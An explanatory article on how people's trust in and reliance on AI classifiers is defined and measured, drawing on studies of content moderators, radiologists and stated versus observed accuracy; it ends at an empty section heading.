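# What determines users' trust in an AI classifier's decisions when a human stays in the loop

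## Trust, reliance and the human who checks a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories, such as labeling a photograph of skin as melanoma or a harmless mole. In many workplaces, a person looks at the result and makes the final decision. For example, a content moderator reads a post that a classifier has flagged as harassment and either removes it or leaves it up. Engineers call this having a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews, decides on or corrects the classifier's outputs.

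Some of a classifier's flags are right and some are wrong, and a moderator can't tell for certain from the screen which are which. Moderators who remove every flagged post only add delay, while those who ignore the flags lose whatever the classifier can detect that a tired reader misses. Between those extremes, how moderators handle flags depends a good deal on how far they trust the classifier. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, trace research on trust in automated aids back to 1987, long before anyone used machine learning to moderate social media.

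Humans now do a shrinking share of moderation. In March, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would transform its content enforcement over the next few years. By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to an Axios report cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Social Media Today reported that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU without human review in the second half of 2025. The remaining reviewers presumably see a harder mix of posts than their predecessors did.

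### What the classifier outputs, and how it errs

Many classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 for a category, then turn it into a verdict using a threshold set by their designers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied a system of this kind with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. For each X-ray of a dog, the system averaged the estimates of eight neural networks on 33 possible findings and showed a red triangle beside any finding whose average reached 0.6. The radiologists could see both the triangle and the score. Such a score is called a confidence score, and it is the classifier's estimate of the probability that it is right. The researchers warned participants that these scores might not match real frequencies.

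A classifier with two possible verdicts can err in two ways. A false positive is a flag on something that is not there, such as a harmless post marked as harassment. A false negative is a miss. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts, flags and non-flags together, that are correct. The radiologists' 40 X-rays gave 1,320 verdicts, and the error rates that Fogliato and colleagues published work out to roughly these counts:

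| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System raised a flag | 75 | 69 | 144 |
| System raised no flag | 16 | 1,160 | 1,176 |
| Total | 91 | 1,229 | 1,320 |

The system was right 94% of the time. It wrongly flagged 6% of the absent findings and missed 18% of the present ones. Yet only 52% of its flags were correct, because absent findings were so common that a 6% error rate among them produced nearly as many false flags as true ones. A system that never raised a flag would have been 93% accurate on the same images. A radiologist who takes "94% accurate" to mean that a red triangle is 94% likely to be right is seriously mistaken.

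TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions were correct. This figure covers only the content its systems acted on, so it excludes the harmful posts they missed.

Calling a decision correct also requires a standard. For the X-rays, a finding counted as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the image earlier saw it. Those radiologists agreed only weakly, partly because the researchers had deliberately picked difficult images. Moderators deciding what counts as harassment face a similar problem. In any study, some apparent classifier error is disagreement among the people who set the standard.

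### Who looks first

The order in which the person and the classifier judge a case varies between workplaces. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 105 studies published between 2013 and June 2023 and found 131 distinct sequences of interaction. In 67, the user saw the case and the AI's output together. In 28, the user made a provisional judgement before seeing the output and could then revise it. Only nine let users adjust or correct the AI's output, as a moderator would by relabelling a post from "harassment" to "satire". In some of these, changing the inputs produced a new output at once; in others, the system stored the user's correction for later retraining. In 25 sequences the user had to ask for the AI's help, and in nine the user or the AI could hand the decision over to the other.

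Fogliato and colleagues compared the two most common arrangements. Eleven radiologists saw the system's output from the start, and eight had to make a provisional diagnosis before seeing it. Final diagnoses matched the system's verdict on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. These overall rates hide much of the difference because most findings were plainly absent. When the system flagged a finding, radiologists reported it 71% of the time if they saw the output first and 65% if they judged first. Psychologists use the term anchoring for this pull towards the first information a person receives.

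The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and they mostly kept their diagnosis even when the system disagreed. On findings where experts could be expected to agree about the truth, radiologists who saw the output first were more accurate than those who judged first when the system was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%), though the second gap is within the margin of error for groups this small.

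Other experiments do not settle whether it is better for users to judge a case before or after seeing the classifier's output. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes the effect of the order on decisions as not entirely clear, and cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which judging first improved the joint performance of person and classifier. Judging first also helps researchers because it records what the user thought before the classifier could influence them.

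### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean either a feeling about a classifier or the act of going along with it, but researchers keep the two separate. Most of them start from the definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which is the attitude that an agent, possibly a machine, will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". For a moderator who reviews a classifier's flags, the goal is to remove harmful posts and spare harmless ones, and the uncertainty is whether a given flag is right. The definition also requires that something be at stake, and here both the person who wrote the post and the moderator, whose decisions a supervisor will audit, have something to lose.

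Reliance is what the user does, which here means following the classifier's output or not. Lee and See treated trust as part of a sequence borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere, so an operator may trust an automated aid but leave it off because engaging it takes too long or because they are more confident in their own skill.

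In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions by proposing that people weigh trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive, and that this results in trust as an intention. The attitude definition is more useful for studying classifiers because it leaves open whether trust leads to reliance, so researchers can test this in an experiment.

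People sometimes rely more on a source they trust less. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they trusted human experts more than AI systems but turned to the AI more, because it was available at two in the morning and they could ask it questions without embarrassment. The students were judging written answers, not a classifier's decisions, but a moderator with a quota of posts per hour could similarly accept flags for lack of time to question them. An observer who saw only the moderator's decisions would mistake this for trust. Researchers therefore tend to measure trust with questionnaires and reliance with recorded choices. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that measures of trust do not reveal whether people rely on AI advice when they should.

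A classifier's trustworthiness is how well it performs on the cases at hand, whatever its users think of it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) also distinguishes trust, an attitude, from trustworthiness, a property, and adds that both depend on the task, so a person can sensibly trust a system for one job and not for another. In November 2026, Meta employees complained that the company's AI moderation systems removed posts they should have left alone and struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which drew on a Guardian investigation. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average. Both statements could be true, since a system can make fewer mistakes on average and still do badly in some languages,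 so a moderator reviewing posts in Swahili needs to know the error rate in Swahili.

Users' reliance on a classifier can fail to match its trustworthiness in two ways. Over-reliance is following the classifier when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See used the older terms misuse and disuse. Their example of misuse was the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene while a faulty navigation system took it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse was paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. In medicine, Wong and colleagues point to radiologists who read images less well because they rely on computer detection aids, and to clinicians who override medication warnings after seeing too many that did not matter.

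Suppose the moderator first judges a post harmless and the classifier then flags it. If the post is harmless, removing it is over-reliance and keeping it is justified self-reliance. If the post is harmful, removing it is justified reliance on the classifier and keeping it is under-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts decisions this way, but notes that when the user and the AI agree from the start, the final decision doesn't show whether the user relied on the AI. A moderator who already thought a flagged post was harmful may have removed it because of the flag or because of their own reading.

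Appropriate reliance means following the classifier when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong. This requires more than calibrated trust, which is trust that matches the classifier's trustworthiness, because the user must also judge whether each output is correct.

### From performance to reliance

Users can't observe a classifier's trustworthiness directly. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025), Schlicker, Baum and colleagues set out the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which describes how people estimate it. They adapted the model from psychological theories of how people judge one another's personalities. For example, people infer extraversion, which they can't observe directly either, from talkativeness or colourful clothes, with varying success.

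For a classifier, the equivalent of the wardrobe is any piece of evidence that seems to reveal how good the system is. Schlicker and colleagues call these cues. A published accuracy figure is one, and so are a confidence score, an explanation, an output the user knows to be wrong, a colleague's recommendation and the logo on the login page. The model then follows a cue from the system to the user:

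1. The classifier's actual performance produces cues of differing relevance. Test results on the same task say a lot about performance. A famous brand says less, and a humanlike interface may say nothing.
2. Relevant cues have to be available. The quality of the training data would tell a dermatologist a great deal, but the dermatologist usually cannot inspect it.
3. The user has to detect the cue, and may not if they are in a hurry or if the information sits behind an inconspicuous link.
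4. The user has to interpret and weigh it. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that lay people give a handful of personal experiences more weight than large-scale test results, and that early errors count for more than later ones.

These steps produce perceived trustworthiness, the user's own view of how good the classifier is. This view and the person's general readiness to trust shape how much they trust the classifier. The user then weighs the stakes and decides whether to rely on the output. A failure at any step can make the user's estimate inaccurate. For example, the user may never see an excellent test report, or may pay close attention to an irrelevant cue and become confident in a wrong estimate.

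Cues also pass from person to person. A developer tests the system and writes a summary, a certifying body reads the summary and issues a label, and a hospital buys the system because of the label. By the time a doctor sees the system, much of the evidence about it is other people's judgements, made for other purposes. Those people had to decide whether the system was good enough overall, but the doctor must also decide whether it is wrong about this patient, as a system with 95% accuracy is in 5% of cases.

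Schlicker and colleagues define actual trustworthiness more broadly than performance, as the fit between a system and a particular user's standards. A novice might reasonably be satisfied with a melanoma classifier that is 85% accurate, while a specialist who does better unaided might want 95%. The system's performance can also differ between users, such as 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin. Most experiments measure only performance, because experimenters can count correct outputs. Their model comes from a conceptual paper without an experiment, so the evidence for each link in it has to come from studies that manipulate one cue at a time.

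### Reading the experiments

In a randomised experiment, chance decides which participants get which treatment. A researcher might flip a coin for each of 200 moderators to decide whether to tell them that the classifier is 95% accurate or 70% accurate. Chance spreads experience, mood and everything else roughly evenly across the two groups, so if trust differs by more than chance would explain, the stated number caused the difference. Fogliato and colleagues balanced their groups on years of experience and previous work labelling data for AI. Randomisation also guards, on average, against differences that a researcher hasn't thought to balance.

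A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they rise in step). It is weak evidence of cause. If moderators who trust a classifier more also follow it more, trust may be increasing reliance, using the classifier may be building trust, or inexperience may be raising both.

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, though Fogliato and colleagues chose a looser limit of 0.1. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points on questions it had got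 wrong (p = 0.213). Chance alone would rarely produce the larger gain but could easily produce the smaller one, though the smaller gain may still be real. Showing that the two gains differ from each other would require a separate test, even though only one is significant.

A p-value is also a poor guide to the size of an effect. Even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant with enough participants, while a sizeable one may not be significant in a study of 19 radiologists. Researchers therefore also report effect sizes such as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores around their average. If one group of moderators rates its trust at 5.0 on a seven-point scale, another at 4.4, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then d is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium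 and 0.8 large.

Researchers use partial eta squared in experiments that vary several factors at once, such as stated accuracy and the order of review. It is the variation in the results that one factor accounts for, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that nothing in the study explains. A value of 0.06 for stated accuracy means that it accounts for 6% of the variation that remains after excluding the other factors' contributions. By convention, 0.01 is a small effect, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large. These basic calculations treat each observation as independent, but when one moderator judges 40 posts, the judgements are related. Researchers then often use mixed-effects models, which are regressions that allow for repeated measurements from the same people and the same cases.

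## How trust is measured

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure how much moderators trust a classifier by asking them. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. Other researchers record what users do with a system's outputs and treat that as a sign of trust. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same people.

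### Questionnaires

In the most widely used questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, respondents rate 12 statements about an automated system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and the other seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable". Researchers often call it the Trust in Automation Scale, so it is easily confused with a 19-item questionnaire that Körber published in 2019 under nearly the same name. Körber's questionnaire also covers the system's reliability, the user's understanding of it and the intentions of its developers. The Human-Computer Trust questionnaire, which Madsen and Gregor published in 2000, is also common. Its 25 items cover how understandable, competent and reliable the system seems, and how much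 faith and personal attachment the user feels.

Many researchers write their own trust questions instead of using a published questionnaire. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found that home-made scales were more common than any published one, and that most consisted of a single question about how much the participant trusts the system. A single question takes a few seconds, so researchers can repeat it after every few cases to track changes in trust, whereas a 12-item questionnaire interrupts the work and is usually given only at the end. However, nobody has checked what a home-made question measures, and its results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

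In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) cut the 12 statements in Jian's trust scale to three, which cover whether the respondent is confident in the system, finds it reliable and can trust it. In one test, participants read about an assistant that recommended phone plans. Some read that its last recommendation had worked out well, and others that it had left them with poor reception for six months. Average trust on the short form was 5.22 in the first group and 2.66 in the second. The gap was narrower on the full scale, where the averages were 5.05 and 3.45.

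Lee and See's sequence of belief, attitude, intention and behaviour helps distinguish what such items measure. "The AI assistant is reliable" is a belief about the system, while "I can trust the AI assistant" is an attitude. McGrath and colleagues also used "I would follow the system's recommendation", which is an intention. Questionnaires often mix these, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out. Some researchers infer trust from a user's estimate of how accurate the system is. Kohn and colleagues warn against relying on that estimate alone, since perceived accuracy is only one of the things that may lead to trust.

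Researchers also disagree about whether Jian's questionnaire should produce one score or two. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot, with one system working well and the other failing. The failing chatbot gave wrong answers, such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Trust in the chatbot averaged 4.57 when it worked and 2.00 when it failed, so the questionnaire detects large differences in performance. But answers to the trust and distrust items were less strongly opposed than Jian and colleagues had found, with a correlation of −0.70 rather than about −0.95. A statistical model with two factors also fitted the answers much better than a model with one. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise against a single overall score.

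Their advice matters for a moderator who has never used the classifier and answers 1 to every item because they have no grounds for trust or suspicion. The usual overall score reverses the five distrust items, so a 1 becomes a 7, and then averages all 12. This moderator's score is (5 × 7 + 7 × 1) / 12 = 3.5, which is near the middle of the scale and looks like moderate trust.

McGrath and colleagues also found two clusters of items, but they kept the single score because answers to all 12 items were highly consistent with one another. Both teams acknowledge that the second cluster may come from the negative wording of the distrust items, which some respondents misread. Until someone settles that, publishing both scores is safer.

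### Recorded choices

When a classifier's output is a category, researchers mostly describe reliance with two fractions:

- Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the classifier's output / all decisions
- Switch fraction = initial disagreements in which the user changes to the classifier's answer / all initial disagreements

Suppose a moderator judges whether each of 100 posts is harassment, sees the classifier's verdict on each, and then makes a final decision. At first they disagree with the classifier on 30 posts. They switch to its answer on 18 of those and keep their answer on the 70 posts where they already agreed. The agreement fraction is (70 + 18) / 100 = 88%, and the switch fraction is 18 / 30 = 60%.

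The 88% looks like heavy reliance, but 70 of the 88 matching decisions were ones the moderator had already made alone. Moderators who respond to the classifier in quite different ways can all arrive at the same figure:

| | Initial disagreements | Switches | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator A | 30 | 18 | 88% | 60% |
| Moderator B | 12 | 0 | 88% | 0% |
| Moderator C | 60 | 48 | 88% | 80% |

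Moderator B would have made the same 100 decisions with the classifier turned off. The agreement fraction is least informative when most cases are easy or one category dominates, as with the veterinary radiologists' X-rays, because almost any competent user will then agree with a competent classifier.

The switch fraction has weaknesses too. Moderator B's is based on only 12 posts, and a user who initially disagrees on three posts can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Each moderator's fraction also covers different posts, which may be harder for one moderator than for another. And moderators might have made some of the switches anyway, after thinking again.

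Researchers need to know what the user thought before seeing the output to calculate a switch fraction. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked users for a first decision. First decisions were much rarer in the broader set of studies that Gomez and colleagues reviewed. The difference is partly because Raees and Papangelis included only experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and many measures of appropriate reliance require a first decision.

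If the user answers with a number, such as the probability that a mole is a melanoma, they can move part of the way towards the classifier's answer. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

A weight of 0 means that the user ignored the advice, 1 means that they adopted it, and 0.5 means that they moved halfway. The weight is negative if they moved away from the advice, and it can also exceed 1. In an example from Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the Wharton business school, a user starts at 25%, sees that the AI's estimate is 50%, and ends at 75%. The weight is (75 − 25) / (50 − 25) = 2, because the user moved twice the distance to the AI's estimate. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues used this measure in two experiments, in which 800 and 711 people predicted whether couples who met through speed dating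 would want a second date.

Ahn and colleagues regard such a jump as irrational overtrust, and it usually would be. But 75% would be the correct combined estimate if only 10% of couples wanted a second date, and the user and the AI had each started from that figure and then drawn on entirely separate evidence.

The weight is undefined when the user's first answer equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. Someone who moves from 49% to 55% on advice of 50% gets a weight of 6. A mean weight of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because it could come from a user who always moves halfway to the advice or from one who fully adopts it half the time and ignores it otherwise.

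*The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (Shafti, Derks and colleagues, 2022) used the difference between participants' final and first answers. Its 167 participants predicted students' grades, saw an AI's prediction and could then revise their own. The difference is not divided by the distance between the first answer and the AI's prediction, so a shift of two points counts the same whether that distance was two points or ten. The paper presents the shift as a measure of trust itself, and as preferable to questionnaires, because people adjust their answers towards what seems desirable and use rating scales differently.

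Questionnaires are an imperfect measure of trust, but so is whether people change their decisions to match an AI's advice. Kohn and colleagues point out that people also follow automated advice because they are busy, and rely more on themselves when the risk is high. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials.

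Decision time and checking, which Kohn and colleagues list among the possible signs of trust, are also hard to interpret. A moderator who opens the whole thread before deciding on a flag may doubt the classifier. One who accepts the flag within a second may trust it, or may be behind on their quota.

### Does asking first change the answer?

A user who has committed to a first judgement may treat the classifier's output differently from one who hasn't. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Trust is the Same*, an online experiment that 298 of 300 participants finished. Participants imagined that they worked in a university's student support office. For each of 15 second-year students, they saw a table of grades, exams, family background and tuition payments, and decided whether the student was on track to graduate or in danger of dropping out. The students came from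 a real Portuguese dataset, so the researchers knew each one's actual outcome.

Participants also saw an AI prediction for every student. The researchers scripted these predictions so that 11 of the 15 (73%) were right, because people they had tested beforehand were right about 70% of the time. If the AI had been much more accurate, participants would have had little reason not to follow it.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. In the two one-step groups, 152 people saw the prediction together with the student's data and made one decision. In the two two-step groups, 146 people decided first, then saw the prediction and decided again. About half of the people in each procedure also saw an explanation, which highlighted the three facts about the student that best fitted the prediction. Participants learned which decisions were right only after they had filled in a shortened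 version of the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire.

Reported trust averaged 3.22 on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants' final decisions matched the AI's predictions 73% of the time. When participants in the two-step groups initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its prediction 35% of the time. These two rates imply that first decisions matched the AI's predictions for roughly 60% of students, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the AI.

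Reported trust correlated only weakly with reliance, at 0.25 for both the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. Squaring that correlation shows that a straight-line relation between reported trust and either measure accounts for about 6% of the variation. Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are distinct and that researchers should evaluate them separately.

Some of the weakness is probably due to noise, however. Each participant made only 15 decisions, too few to measure one person's tendency to accept predictions precisely. If every participant had had the same 73% tendency to accept a prediction, chance alone could have given their agreement fractions a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points, and the actual figure was 12.5. That much noise limits how strongly the agreement fraction can correlate with a separate measure, such as a questionnaire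 score. All participants also saw the same 15 predictions, which left less room for their trust to differ than if some had used a good system and others a bad one.

McGrath and colleagues varied the quality of the system, and in their first two studies, statistical models that included trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use it. But those participants had only read about the system, and they rated their trust and their intentions one after the other. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.43 between trust and following the AI's advice across all participants, but negative correlations within each of the conditions it lists. This pattern is strange enough that the overall figure is weak evidence of a link between the two.

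The two-step procedure increased over-reliance. In Spillner and colleagues' mixed-effects model, it multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6 (log-odds coefficient 0.46, p = 0.001). Someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong predictions would accept about 61% of them. The procedure may also have raised overall agreement, but that effect was smaller and fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

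Earlier experiments had found the opposite. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found less over-reliance when people decided first than when they saw the AI's advice and an explanation from the start. The veterinary radiologists who judged first also reported fewer of the findings that the system flagged. Spillner and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that their participants became more open to the AI's view because they had already put effort into each case. Their result also depends on only four wrong predictions, the same four for everyone, and on hypothetical decisions by people with nothing at stake. Radiologists reading X-rays have more reason to stand by a first diagnosis, so the effect may well differ between professions and tasks.

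An effect in either direction is a problem for measurement. If moderators normally see the flag with the post, researchers can't calculate a switch fraction without asking for a first judgement, which changes the job they are studying. They can instead have a separate group judge the same posts without the classifier. This shows how often people would agree with the classifier without seeing its flags, but not which individual decisions the classifier changed. Spillner and colleagues recommend using the two-step procedure to learn how people's intuitions differ from the AI's decisions, and testing any finished design in its users' real workflow.

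### Choosing a measure

To learn whether moderators will welcome or resent a classifier, a platform needs to ask them. To predict how many flagged posts will be removed, it needs the agreement fraction among flagged posts, regardless of whether moderators would have removed those posts anyway. To learn whether the classifier changes moderators' minds, it needs the switch fraction, or the weight of advice if moderators give probabilities. None of these figures shows whether the changes were improvements, which requires measures that separate following correct outputs from following wrong ones. A researcher who uses the agreement fraction to measure trust also can't treat users' initial agreement with the classifier as an independent cause of that trust, because the fraction includes that initial agreement.

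Studies that measure trust differently can reach different conclusions without either being wrong. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants who rated their own knowledge of the subject more highly reported more trust in the AI but did not rely on it more. Reported trust was higher with explanations than without them in the two-step groups (3.34 versus 3.20) and lower in the one-step groups (3.09 versus 3.25), but explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance. A study that recorded only participants' choices would have missed these differences in reported trust, which came from the questionnaire.

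Ratings can also be a more sensitive measure of trust than reliance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants who never learned the right answers relied equally on good and bad advisors, but their ratings still partly reflected the difference.

Two measures of behaviour can diverge in the same way. Suppose an update brings the classifier closer to Moderator A's own judgement, so that the two initially disagree on 10 posts in 100 instead of 30, and the moderator still switches to the classifier's decision on 60% of those. The agreement fraction rises from 88% to 96%, while the switch fraction stays at 60%. Two studies could therefore both measure correctly and still disagree about whether the update increased reliance.

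## Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

A moderator can learn how accurate a classifier is in two ways. The platform can give them a figure, such as 95% in training materials, which is the classifier's stated accuracy. The moderator can also find out later, from appeals, audits or a supervisor's corrections, which of the classifier's verdicts were right. The share of correct verdicts among those cases is its observed accuracy.

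Stated and observed accuracy often differ. Developers usually calculate stated accuracy on held-out data, which are labelled cases set aside during training. Those cases may be older or easier than the posts that reach the moderator, or in another language. Observed accuracy is based on posts that do reach the moderator, but usually only a few of them, and rarely a fair sample. For instance, people appeal when a platform removes their posts, but not when it misses a harmful one.

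### A stated figure, then a track record

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested how stated and observed accuracy together affect trust. They ran three experiments with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each of 40 real speed dates, participants read about one of the people on the date, including what that person valued in a partner and how they had rated their date. Participants predicted whether the person would want to see the date again, saw a model's yes-or-no prediction, and could then change their answer.

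The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, and the others read that it had predicted correctly for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large dataset. The researchers had built four models with those accuracies, so the statements were true. They chose 40 dates on which all four models made the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came only from the stated accuracy. After 20 dates, a screen showed participants their own accuracy and the model's accuracy, which was 80% for everyone.

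Before they saw that screen, participants followed the model more when its stated accuracy was high. Stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switch fractions, a medium effect, and 3.6% of the variation in agreement fractions. The increase came mainly from participants who had read a figure of 90% or 95%. Those who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had read no figure.

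After the screen, the two effects shrank to 1.4% and 0.7%, but both remained statistically significant. Participants' ratings of their own trust declined in the same way, but participants gave both ratings from memory at the end. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

In the second experiment, 757 people read a stated accuracy of either 60% or 90%. For some, the model then got all of the first 20 dates right, and those who had read the higher figure continued to follow it more. For others, it got only 55% right, and the stated figure then had no detectable effect. A bad record seems to weaken the effect of stated accuracy without removing it, because in the third experiment, which had 1,042 participants and used stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the stated figure still had an effect after the same 55% record.

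In the third experiment, participants saw the model get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates right, and then everyone saw identical predictions. People who had seen a better record switched to the model's answer more often, regardless of the stated accuracy they had read.

In the first experiment, people did not trust the model less when its record fell short of its stated accuracy. Even participants who had read 95% and then saw 80% agreed with the model more afterwards. Yin and colleagues looked for an explanation in the data and found that people seemed to compare the model's accuracy with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the model on the first 20 dates, so nearly everyone saw that it had done better than they had. The exception was participants who had read 90% and then saw 55%, who did not follow the model significantly more even if their own accuracy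 was below 55%.

"Observed accuracy" has a limited meaning in these experiments. Participants saw a second accuracy figure, for the 20 cases they had just seen, but never learned which predictions were wrong. A moderator who discovers that the classifier flagged a birthday greeting as harassment sees a specific error, which is more vivid than an accuracy figure.

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, separated an AI's stated accuracy from its actual accuracy by sometimes giving participants a false figure. Participants judged whether photographs showed real or computer-generated faces, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. The table shows how often their answers matched the AI's.

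| | AI is 60% accurate | AI is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| No stated accuracy | 55.8% | 62.8% |
| Stated accuracy of 60% | 55.7% | 62.4% |
| Stated accuracy of 90% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

Stating an accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised agreement by three or four percentage points. Each of the four groups given a figure had only 50 people, whose individual agreement rates varied widely, so neither gap is distinguishable from chance on its own. The AI's actual accuracy changed agreement by six or seven points. The published procedure has no step where participants learned the right answers, and Boyd and colleagues conclude that people can sense an AI's performance without being told.

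However, some of that difference would appear even if participants ignored the AI. Participants working alone were right about 56% of the time. With that accuracy, and with errors unrelated to the AI's, they would agree with the better AI on about 55% of faces (0.56 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.1) and with the worse one on about 51%, which would account for roughly half of the gap. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants relied equally on good and bad advisors, which is another reason to doubt that users can reliably sense accuracy without feedback.

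### Learning the outcome of every case

In *User Trust Dynamics* (2017), Yu, Conway and colleagues gave 21 people a quality-control task in an imaginary factory that made drinking glasses. A warning light showed whether an automatic monitor had classified a glass as faulty, and participants decided, without seeing the glass, whether to pass it or examine it. After each decision, they saw the glass's true condition and rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7. Each person worked through 30 glasses with each of four monitors, which were right 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

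Trust in the three imperfect monitors began at about the same level and took 20 glasses or more to settle. It declined for the 70% monitor but not for the 80% one, so Yu and colleagues suggested that the accuracy needed to maintain trust lay somewhere between the two. In a 2019 follow-up with 30 people and seven monitors, ranging from 30% to 90% accurate, they put the threshold at 70%. Trust rose for monitors above that level and fell for those below it. *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, by Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, describes this experiment as mainly correlational.

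This threshold probably doesn't apply to classifiers in general. The participants could not see the glasses before deciding, so, unlike the people judging speed dates, they had no skill of their own to compare with the monitor's. Both experiments also began with a flawless monitor, which may have raised expectations of the monitors that followed. If people start with some trust in a monitor, it will tend to fall when the record is worse than they expected, so the threshold will depend on their initial level of trust.

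Following a monitor in proportion to its accuracy does not produce the best decisions either. In the follow-up, participants' reliance was roughly 0.52 + 0.47 × perceived accuracy, so they followed a monitor that seemed 70% accurate on about 85% of glasses. If it really were 70% accurate and they rejected advice at random, they would be right 64% of the time (0.85 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.3). Always following it would make them right 70% of the time, so rejecting advice helps only if users have some idea which advice is wrong.

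*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared the effects of learning outcomes and seeing explanations in two speed-dating experiments. Participants first estimated 12 couples' chances of a second date alone, then estimated them again with an AI's estimates in view. After each couple, half of the groups learned the actual outcome. Some groups saw a chart of the factors that mattered most to the AI, either overall or for that particular couple.

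Learning the outcomes raised the weight that participants gave to the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The explanatory charts raised it by 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of the four estimates was statistically significant. But all four were positive, and their margins of error overlap with those for outcome feedback, so explanations may well have had an effect a third to half as large. Knowledge at Wharton overstated these results when it presented them as a rejection of the belief that people trust AI more when they understand it.

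Feedback improved accuracy modestly. Participants' average error fell by 18.5% after they saw the AI's estimates with feedback alone, compared with 14.6% with neither feedback nor a chart. The benefit of feedback was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the second. Feedback increased trust partly because this AI was more accurate than the participants on average. When following the AI had made an estimate worse, participants gave it less weight on the next couple of estimates.

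Many users can't get such feedback. Ahn and colleagues give the example of predicting a disease that may not develop for years. In other jobs the feedback is one-sided, as when a bank never learns whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. These users depend more on the stated figure.

### Explaining the stated figure

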